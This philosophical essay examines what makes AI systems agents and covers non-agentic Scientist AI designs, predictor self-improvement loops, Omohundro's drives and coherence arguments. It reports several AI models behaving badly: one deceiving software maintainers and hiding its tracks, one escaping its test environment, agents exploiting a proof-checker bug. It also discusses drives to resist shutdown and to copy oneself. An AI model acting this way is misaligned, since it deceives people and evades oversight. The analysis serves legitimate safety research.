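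An ordinary thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test of agency because it doesn't adapt to what its actions do. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the policy it produces generally does not, because it is fixed once training ends.

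Orseau and colleagues say that the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the part that proposes moves, strongly invites the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the board. On Kenton and colleagues' criterion, however, the same network would not be an agent after training. A singularity built from fixed policies like this one would then involve artificial agents only if the training processes counted as agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' criterion and notes that conditions for agency in AI research are generally much looser than those for people.

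### Frames of reference

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the algorithm labels the position as the goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency has this character. They start from a version of the 2009 definition, divided into four conditions, and claim that each requires a choice by the observer. Together, these choices make up a reference frame:

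- **A boundary.** A thermostat may or may not include the heater that it controls.
- **A set of causal variables.** These determine whether the system is the source of what it does.
- **A principle for recognising goals.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all.
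- **A standard for adaptation.** A program that gives a fixed answer to each input changes its output when the input changes, but it never changes the rule that links them. Either can count as adapting or failing to adapt.

The last of these also makes Kenton and colleagues' test harder to apply to language models. Suppose a user tells a trained model that the reader will see only the first line of its answer, and the model puts its conclusion there. The model has responded to a change in what its words will do, but the user's message is part of its input, and the rule that maps inputs to answers has not changed. Someone could describe a person's response to news in the same way if they counted everything the person had ever seen or heard as input.

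Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which is the weakest part of their argument. A fact can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. For example, a train passenger may be sitting still relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Some frames are also more useful than others. A frame in which rocks try to convince people that they are rocks doesn't help anyone predict anything, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness might select among frames. Every sensible frame could also give the same result for a particular system, such as an adult human. However, nobody has exact rules for converting judgments of agency from one frame to another, as physicists do for speeds. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

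*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their view makes agency depend on a perspective, and so prevents it from being an objective feature of a system. The train example shows that this conclusion does not follow. The paper instead orders systems into three classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest class.

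Other proposals from 2026 also look for fixed conditions. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) gives three, for a system in state S that takes action A and ends up in state S′:

- **Choice:** H(A | S) > 0. The state leaves some uncertainty about the action.
- **Effect:** MI(A; S′ | S) > 0. The action carries information about the next state that the current state does not.
- **Predictive asymmetry:** |ΔH| > 0. Predicting forwards and predicting backwards involve different amounts of uncertainty.

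As stated, these conditions seem too easy to meet. A machine could toss a coin each minute and turn a lamp on or off according to the result. The lamp's current state does not determine the toss, and the toss determines the lamp's next state. Anyone who sees the toss can predict that next state exactly but cannot work out whether the lamp was on before. The machine passes all three tests without having a goal. Keshet (2026) makes a related point in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* about language models, which often pick each word by a weighted random draw. The draw makes the output vary, but Keshet denies that this amounts to choice.

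*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a more demanding test, which requires standing intent, perception of a situation, appraisal of what matters in it, selection under constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any of these may react or optimise, but it is not an agent in this sense. The coin-tossing machine would fail this test. A program with no intent that lasted beyond the current question would presumably fail too.

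### Six cases

The six main approaches give very different results for the same systems. In the table, the chess program searches through possible moves, the language model has finished training and answers a single question, and the market consists of many people buying and selling wheat. Many of the results come from applying a definition to a case its authors did not discuss. The last column covers Abel and colleagues, and gives a choice that the result would depend on.

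| Case | Intentional stance | Minimal agency | Five dimensions | Agent or device | Would adapt if effects changed | A choice the frame must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | Very low; no planning or reasons | About even | No, but yes with its designers | Is a steady temperature a goal? |
| Bacterium | Yes, for simple behaviour | Yes | Minimal goals, autonomy and efficacy | Close | Probably not, but yes with its evolution | Which changes count as adapting? |
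| Chess program | Yes | No | Goals and perhaps planning; little efficacy | Agent | Yes, if it can take in new rules | Do its moves originate in it or its programmers? |
| Language model, one question | Yes, within limits | No | A goal, but no autonomy or efficacy | Probably agent | Generally not, but yes with its training | Is the user's question part of the system? |
| Corporation | Yes | Disputable | High on most; reasons disputable | Agent | Yes | Are the staff inside the boundary? |
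| Market | Seldom | No | Little or none | Probably device | No, though its traders would | Is balancing supply and demand a goal? |

Two of the tests measure different qualities, and the bacterium and the chess program get opposite results on them. The test of minimal agency is whether anything matters to the system's own survival, and the other is whether the system's behaviour depends on what its actions bring about. The bacterium is the standard example of minimal agency, but if sugar became poisonous overnight, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, and so fail the second test. Natural selection might produce descendants that avoided sugar, much as designers might build a different thermostat. The chess program fails the test of minimal agency because it has nothing at stake when it loses. It passes the second test because it could search for quite different moves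 if given the rule that the first player to be checkmated wins.

Corporations do well on tests of agency because people predict their behavior from their aims and because they respond to consequences. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a firm that would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to prices. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) cites the philosopher Peter French's argument that a company's rules and chain of command turn its members' decisions into a decision of the company. Minimal agency is the difficult test for corporations because, although a corporation recruits its own members and can go bankrupt, the law partly sets its boundary.

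A market has no such chain of command. Its price tends to rise when buyers want more wheat than sellers have, which tends to restore the balance, so the market looks a little like a thermostat. It also fails as a thermostat does. In a speculative bubble, rising prices attract buyers instead of deterring them, so the same tendency drives the price further from balance. Individual traders may notice and change their behaviour, but they are pursuing their own goals.

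The verdicts on the language model are the least secure. Dung says that people can best predict a sufficiently complex model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately, but that the model waits for a prompt and its text affects the world only when somebody acts on it. A single answer is also very little behaviour to infer a goal from. The same model, with no internal change, would score much higher on autonomy and efficacy if it ran in software that let it send messages, run programs and continue without further prompts.

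### Whether language models can be autonomous

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They apply the three conditions of minimal agency to ChatGPT. It fails the condition of individuality because it does not produce or sustain itself, and people have to build it and keep it running. It is also unclear which thing the agent would be. The candidates include the text passing through the system, the fixed operations that transform that text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

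ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because its existence does not depend on its answers and because its developers chose what counted as an error in training. Barandiaran and Almendros see a sign of this in how it handled mistakes. It could often find a mistake when a user asked it to check an answer, but it did not do so unprompted. ChatGPT fails the asymmetry condition only in part. It responds to a prompt instead of starting the exchange, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and software that calls it repeatedly gives it more influence over what happens next.

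The sign has become less reliable, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often catch and correct their own mistakes. This doesn't refute the argument, since the standard by which such a model corrects itself still comes from training. The three conditions also remain in use. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts that language models lack autonomy in the enactive sense, but holds that they may still be part of a social interaction because they help maintain a conversation.

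Barandiaran and Almendros concede that their conclusion depends on their theory of mind. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they say, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Dung's account, published before their paper, offers a reply of this kind. Dung argues that a theory of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance, and should allow for agents with different origins and materials. Otherwise it would imply that an AI system with the same behaviour and functions as a human being was not an agent, which Dung finds implausible.

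Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that they do not require cells. A machine that built and repaired itself, and could perish if it did this badly, might meet all their conditions. Cases where somebody else does the maintenance are harder for them. A woman on life support depends on machines and nurses to stay alive, but she can still decide to sell her house. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that her habits and projects continue to sustain one another, and that her norms come from these. But then a robot with similar habits and projects should also qualify, even if a factory replaced its parts. A language model that answers one question and stops clearly has not developed anything similar, but it would be an open question whether one that kept notes, revised its plans and worked on the same projects for years could do so.

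Their conclusion also leaves open how a model without autonomy will behave. Fourie describes a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute of Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several false identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Its continued existence did not depend on succeeding, so it was not an autonomous agent under the enactive definition. Asking what it was trying to achieve would probably still have helped a maintainer predict its next message.

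## Superintelligence designed without goals of its own

The question-answering programs in the opening example had no goals, and several writers have proposed building very capable AI in roughly that way. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four types of system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts in the world on a lasting mandate. A tool, like most ordinary software, does not pursue goals. Bostrom distinguished oracles from tools because an oracle might have a goal, even if only to answer correctly.

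Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had described tools in more detail in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent can start by making the same calculation about which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only shows the user the result, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences.

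Bostrom's doubts concerned the calculation the two share. A powerful search may find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. If the search also plans its own work, the plan may include obtaining more computing power. He described an experiment in which an evolutionary search was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search kept whatever scored well. So a process without goals can still produce something its users would not have accepted, though this does not make the process an agent.

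In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described superintelligence as a collection of "comprehensive AI services" rather than a single machine. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One of the tasks is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover whatever a single superintelligence could do, including AI research. AI technology then improves recursively, although no program in the collection has the goal of improving itself. Drexler argued that people would not need an agent to get these capabilities, though they could use the services to build one. His argument leaves open whether the collection as a whole might count as an agent.

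### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a much more specific design called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes its observations, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. The model weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated. An inference machine then computes the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, averaged over the theories.

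Suppose the fish in a river are dying. The world model gives a weight of 0.7 to the theory that a factory is poisoning them and 0.3 to the theory that they have a parasite. Somebody asks whether the fish would recover within a year if the factory closed. The first theory makes this 90 per cent likely and the second 10 per cent, so the answer is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The machine outputs this figure and does not recommend closing the factory. In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the approximation closer to the one correct figure, and that a system with only one correct output cannot choose an output for its effects.

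Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a completely paralysed person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another. A program that estimates whether photographs show cats or dogs has no such preference if its training treats all mistakes alike, but it has one if mistakes about cats count double. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness, and reduces the affordances to reporting probabilities. They think dangerous agency needs all three pillars, but they weaken two in case one of the measures fails.

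Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could still predict the system's behavior by treating it as wanting to be accurate. The designers would answer that accuracy on a fixed set of data is not an outcome in the world. The difference matters because a system that wanted its forecasts to come true could act to bring them about, which is one way the designers think agency could return.

The simplest way for a user to turn a predictor without goals into part of an agent is to ask it what an agent would do to reach a certain goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The predictor has not changed, but it and the user together now pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the risk of each answer and withhold the dangerous ones, though they add that this also requires laws and treaties.

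Training could also reintroduce agency. A system rewarded for long-run accuracy could do well by making the world more predictable, so the plan allows training only on fixed data. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next, because a lasting goal would have to be stored somewhere.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem even for a system designed only to predict accurately. If it predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. If it predicts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank survives. Either forecast would be correct, so the system's choice of forecast determines what happens to the bank. The 2025 remedy is to ask for the probability assuming the answer will have no effect. This removes the choice, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

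The last worry is that a theory in the world model might contain a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that every extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions reduce it by a factor of 1,024. But that penalty is small if the longer theory also predicts slightly better over billions of observations. Bengio and colleagues expect hidden aims to make predictions worse, but accept that this threat needs more research.

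### The 2026 version

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in 2026, changed the plan considerably. A single Predictor now assigns the probabilities, and an Explainer helps it by suggesting intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The data also now separate claims from the fact that someone made them. If Smith wrote that a vaccine is safe, the data record that Smith wrote it, and the Predictor treats the vaccine's safety as a separate unknown. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people say instead of learning to imitate how they talk and perhaps scheme.

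Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nobody may select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Observations made after its release can be used only as data for a later training run. Any agency the whole system needs goes into a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor that people can inspect. The scaffold withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. It also chooses openly between self-fulfilling forecasts, using rules that people have checked.

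The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards those errors. They have not measured either number for a real system. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of an agent built around the Predictor.

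The 2026 paper presents a formal argument and a list of requirements, but no finished algorithm for converting the data to their new form. *AI Safety* (2026), published in September, gives the Predictor a supervisory role within a larger system. For instance, an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and separate controls would provide independent checks.

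### A loop made of predictors

Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will help people to design superintelligent systems safely. An intelligence explosion might even run entirely on predictors, in a loop like this one:

1. A program makes 10,000 random changes to the design of the current predictor.
2. The current predictor rates each changed design as promising or unpromising, according to whether it expects a higher score on a fixed test.
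3. A script picks one of the promising designs at random, trains a new predictor from it, and runs the test.
4. If the new predictor scores higher, it replaces the old one. The script adds the result to the data for the next round and starts again.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 changes would each improve the predictor by 10 per cent, and that the rest would not help. An early predictor rates 160 of the 200 as promising, but also 980 of the others, so about one training run in seven succeeds. A later one also rates 160 of the 200 as promising, but only 196 of the others, so nearly one run in two succeeds. As in the earlier example with Chalmers's δ at 1.1, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 successes. That would require about 2,450 training runs with designs picked at random, 350 with the early predictor's ratings and 110 with the later one's. Better predictors therefore make it faster to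 build still better ones, which is the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs. The instruction to start again replaces the motive that Chalmers's argument requires at every step.

The arithmetic assumes that helpful changes stay equally common. If only 20 in 10,000 would help, even the later predictor would need 13 or 14 runs for each success. The loop is also limited by its test. Genewein and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can quickly exhaust a fixed benchmark. Once every design scored full marks, the test could no longer separate better designs from worse ones, and a person or another program would have to keep writing harder tests. They describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents found a bug in the proof checker that let them swap a hard problem for a trivial one. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest would keep a trick like that too, just as the search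 for an oscillator kept the radio.

The loop seems to comply with the 2026 rule about consequences, provided that the test uses fixed data and nobody judges a predictor by how well its recommended designs turned out. But a chain of predictors raises a problem that a single predictor does not. If one predictor happens to overrate designs that share one of its quirks, its successor is more likely to have that quirk and to overrate it in turn. If the quirk doesn't lower test scores, it could spread through the generations as a harmless gene can, without any predictor preferring that outcome. Bengio and colleagues prove their result for one Predictor and leave open whether it extends to several that interact.

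### Where an agent might be

The people who set up this loop are agents on any ordinary view. They wrote the script, chose the test and pay for the electricity. On Davidson's account, they are the agents of what they started, just as the researcher who asked for a better chip layout is. After that, the loop would run unattended until it reached the limits of the test or the computers.

The script fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would keep replacing predictors in the same way even if higher scores began to bring disaster. Each trained predictor also fails, because its policy is fixed. The loop as a whole does better because it adapts to the results of its choices, as evolution and training processes do. If the engineers installed new chips on which large networks trained badly, large designs would start to fail when tested, the failures would enter the data, and later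 predictors would rate such designs lower. Someone could also predict the loop fairly well by saying that it is trying to raise its score. But it need not contain anything like the beliefs and desires that Davidson required, and it fails the test of minimal agency because people keep it running.

Gardner and Baulin (2025) distinguish three kinds of system in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*. "Agential" systems produce and maintain themselves, as only living things arguably do at present. "Agentic" systems are AI systems that give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and "non-agentic" systems are tools that give no such impression. The loop makes its own successors but does not build or repair its hardware, so it is not agential. Whether it is agentic depends on the impression it gives, which a conversational progress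 report might be enough to change. When Bengio and his co-authors call Scientist AI non-agentic, they mean that it has no goals, whatever impression it gives.

Gardner and Baulin suspect that AI research has relied too heavily on the idea of an agent. They point out that language models work by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics. As a direction for research, they suggest that intelligence might arise from the dynamics of whole systems in which nobody has defined an agent, but they do not claim to have built such an intelligence. Their point about mathematics proves less than it may seem to, since a full account of a person's neurons would not contain the word "belief" either.

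### Choosing what to investigate

People fixed the question in the loop in advance, but research also involves deciding what to ask. A critic could object that a system that decides this is already pursuing a goal, because data alone cannot establish that malaria deserves more attention than the number of pebbles on a beach.

The 2025 plan has a partial reply. It ranks experiments by information gain, the amount by which they can be expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose that two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. In one experiment, the first theory gives a positive result a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Whatever the result, one theory will then have a probability of 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty will be

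−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The gain is therefore about 0.53 bits. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result has a gain of zero. A generator proposes experiments, favouring those with a higher gain, and people decide whether to run them. Ranking experiments by gain favours neither theory, so the ranking lacks the most obvious kind of preference.

However, it does favour a future with less uncertainty over one with more, which looks like a goal. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and they would exclude such plans from those it may consider. The need for this precaution suggests that seeking information has something in common with pursuing a goal. The objection therefore has some force against the generator of experiments, but much less against a predictor that only estimates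 what each experiment would show. People also still decide whether the theories are about malaria or pebbles. The 2026 version is easier to defend on this point, because it allows that creative work may need agency and puts that agency in the scaffold.

### Whether superhuman performance needs an agent

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence in terms of performance. It should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in virtually every domain of human activity. This says nothing about goals. They ground the idea, however, in a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised for agents:

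Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the policy π is expected to collect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more.

In this formula, an "agent" is any rule that turns past observations into outputs, so even a rule that only prints zeros has a score. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI uses all the theories that fit its observations to predict what would follow from each action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Scientist AI might predict almost as well as AIXI, but its designers forbid it to choose outputs for their effects, so it could not reach the top of this scale.

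Genewein and colleagues note that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and that adding explicit planning and decision-making would then make a general agent. The addition can be small. If a predictor estimates that medicine will arrive in time with probability 0.8 by one road and 0.6 by another, a rule that sends the lorry down the better road is already a simple planner. Karnofsky's tool lacked little more than such a rule to be an agent. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far current models have already learned to make such decisions implicitly.

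Their theory therefore gives no reason to think that superhuman prediction needs an agent, but some of the activities in their definition consist of acting. Steering a ship through a storm requires a steady stream of decisions, and a crew that consulted an oracle about each one might not be able to act in time. Either the crew would have to act on the predictions quickly enough, or something else would have to do so. Proving theorems and designing chips do not require such rapid decisions, and an intelligence explosion depends mainly on those tasks.

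## Whether capable systems become agents anyway

Predictors alone could perhaps produce an intelligence explosion, but several writers expect capable systems to become agents whether or not anyone plans it. Their reasons include self-improvement, the disadvantages of inconsistent preferences, competition between developers, and the effects of training on difficult tasks.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. He used the example of a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper.

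Such a robot has a reason to improve itself. If it plays ten games a day, it will play 1,000 in 100 days. If it spends the first ten days doubling its speed, it will play 1,800 in the other 90. But a careless change might leave it preferring draughts, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything. A robot with several goals, such as playing both chess and draughts, also has to weigh them against each other. Omohundro expected it to end up with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and to choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

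He then derived drives that are more worrying. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It could play more chess with more computers, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. With a few exceptions, it will also protect its utility function from change.

All of this assumes that the system starts with a goal. In the talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world, so "any design" covers every way of building a goal-seeking system but not systems without goals. If he is right, systems that are already agents will become more consistent and more dangerous. A program that only estimates the chance of rain has no goal that unplugging it would thwart.

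Even in a system with a goal, the drives depend on what the goal covers. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves and positions it searches. Pulling out a plug is not a chess move, so the program cannot plan to prevent it. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot can predict how its actions will affect its own future. An AI system that runs commands on a computer is closer to the robot, because it can represent the possibility that somebody will stop it and may be able to prevent that. The drive to self-improve is also weaker in systems that do short, bounded jobs. With fewer than 20 days left, for example, the robot would play fewer games if it stopped to improve itself.

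### The money pump

Omohundro also needed a reason to think that the robot would maximise expected utility instead of choosing in some other way. He argued that an agent that does not do this can lose resources and get nothing in return. The standard illustration is a money pump. A collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay one unit of money for the swap. She owns A, and a dealer makes her three offers:

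1. She pays one unit to swap A for C.
2. She pays one unit to swap C for B.
3. She pays one unit to swap B for A.

She now owns A again and is three units poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Omohundro thought markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit. He thought a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

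The collector loses three units only because she does not look ahead. If she knows that the dealer will make these offers, and that one refusal ends the trading, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third offer because she prefers A to B. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with A, so she would refuse it, because she prefers C. Accepting the first would then get her C for one unit, which she prefers to keeping A, so she pays once and stops. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the victim pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. Meeting that requirement takes a more carefully designed series of offers.

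Avoiding cycles is also only part of maximising expected utility. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states that people can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
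- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that it would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is a gamble between X and Z that it prefers to Y, and another to which it prefers Y.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem contains no claim about exploitation. Anyone who uses it to forecast AI behavior has to show that an agent would lose something by violating its conditions. Thornley argues that no one can show this for the completeness condition.

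In Thornley's example, a person must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. A dealer could try to exploit this by letting her swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg with a scratch on it. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up with a scratched egg in place of the undamaged one.

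Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, someone who has given up the perfect egg refuses the scratched one and keeps the album. She does not prefer the scratched egg to the album, so the policy does not make her act against any preference. An AI with incomplete preferences could avoid every money pump of this kind by following the same policy, and it still would not count as maximising expected utility.

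The policy works less well for the collector with three paintings. Once she has swapped A for C, it forbids her to take B, because she turned down A and prefers A to B. This stops the pump, but it makes her act against her preference for B over C. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires this assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and hers are not. A defender of Omohundro could also say that someone who follows the policy will look more and more like a person with complete preferences, since each choice restricts the later ones. That may be true, but we still couldn't predict which preferences she will seem to have, because her first choice between the egg and the album was arbitrary.

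Other critics doubt that an advanced system would take much trouble to avoid money pumps. A pump does no harm unless there is a dealer who knows the agent's preferences and can supply the goods. Company boards live with the same weakness. Three directors might rank sites for a new factory as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leeds | Cardiff | Derby |
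| Second | Cardiff | Derby | Leeds |
| Third | Derby | Leeds | Cardiff |

A three-member board that votes by majority can prefer Leeds to Cardiff, Cardiff to Derby, and Derby to Leeds. Firms run by majority vote do well even though their preferences can be inconsistent in this way. Removing every inconsistency also takes computing power that a system might put to better use.

It is also unclear what would follow if an AI did maximise expected utility. The research group AI Impacts notes that any behaviour is consistent with doing so, because some utility function always rates that exact behaviour highest. A rock in a field maximises a function that gives 1 to lying in the field and 0 to everything else. Similarly, the collector can be described as wanting A at noon, C at one o'clock, B at two and A again at three, and as paying to get that sequence.

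Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that there would be pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, though no guarantee of it. Grace counts only the preferences a system actually has, not ones an observer could invent for it. If the collector does not care what time it is, she really is wasting her money, and removing the cycle would make her pursue some outcomes more consistently.

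This seems right about systems that have preferences. A system without preferences will never pay to swap A for C, so the dealer cannot exploit it. A predictor can still be inconsistent in another way. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, a person who trusts it might pay 0.60 for each of two bets that return 1 if they win. She spends 1.20 and gets back 1, whatever the weather. Her loss gives engineers a good reason to correct the predictor, but the correction would improve its probabilities without giving it preferences. As Thornley notes, arguments from sure-loss bets of this kind constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

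### Whether agents outperform tools

Developers may build agents because agents work better. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that AIs that act on their own will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that only compute answers and leave people to approve and carry out every action.

A job of 200 steps illustrates the point about efficiency. If each step takes an AI three seconds, the AI working alone finishes in ten minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking each step, the job takes six hours and 50 minutes. An AI ten times as fast would finish alone in one minute, but would still need six hours and 41 minutes with the checks. The more capable the system is, the more of its speed the checks waste. People could approve a whole plan instead of each step, but the system would then carry it out without them, which is most of what Gwern means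 by an agent.

Gwern claims that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system learns from the results of its choices. Even answering a question can involve choosing which data to look at, which experiment to run and when to stop thinking. A system that learns to make these choices well could outperform one that knows just as much but cannot make them.

Something has to make such choices, but it doesn't have to be a model with goals. In the loop of predictors described earlier, a simple script chose which designs to train, and the results of each round improved the next. Much of what language models can do comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, before anyone trains them to take actions. So developers could put most of the intelligence in a predictor and add a little decision-making around it. Gwern's argument would then apply to the combination, which may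 well be an agent.

The economic case for agents also depends on who bears the losses from their mistakes. A firm whose agent deletes its customers' records may decide that a slower tool would have been better. It has much less reason to prefer the tool if the developer or the public bears the loss.

### Success and wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that agency would emerge even without commercial demand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks produces something like wanting. Hard tasks contain unforeseen obstacles, so rewarding success strengthens whatever makes a system try another route when the first one fails. The resulting system keeps steering towards an outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

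A page on the book's website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, describes this as a tendency for AIs to become "more driven" as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

A system could also succeed through a large stock of habits, like the clockwork mouse that did well while the cheese was usually on the right. Habits fail when the obstacles are new, so Yudkowsky and Soares's case is stronger when the tasks are more varied. The kind of difficulty matters too. Predicting a protein's shape is very hard, but the system gives one answer and has no obstacles in the world to get around. By contrast, o1 had a task to complete, an environment it could act in, and training that rewarded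 results. Its escape is good evidence that agents can be more resourceful than their developers expect, but much weaker evidence that a predictor trained on fixed data would develop goals.

"Something like wanting" would satisfy Dennett's account of agency but not Davidson's, because persistence alone doesn't show that a desire caused the behaviour in the right way.

### Narrow systems and general agents

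Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a specialised agent could not become a general agent, able to act in many different situations, just by improving itself. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, which they accept is a very specialised agent.

Their answer relies on the view, usually traced to David Hume, that action requires both belief and desire. By their definition, an agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. The agent need not feel anything, and, like Dennett, they allow people to attribute desires wherever this helps predict behaviour.

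Some desires are more "productive" than others, which means that they can direct behaviour in a wider range of situations. A rabbit's hunger, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, produces a desire to eat the salad, and in another place it would produce a different desire. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position produces only desires about chess, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. Jebari and Lundborg then reason in three steps:

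1. An agent can learn new beliefs from the world, but it can acquire new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
2. A desire cannot produce another that is more productive than itself.
3. So a system with only narrow desires will stay narrow, however intelligent it becomes, unless something outside it intervenes.

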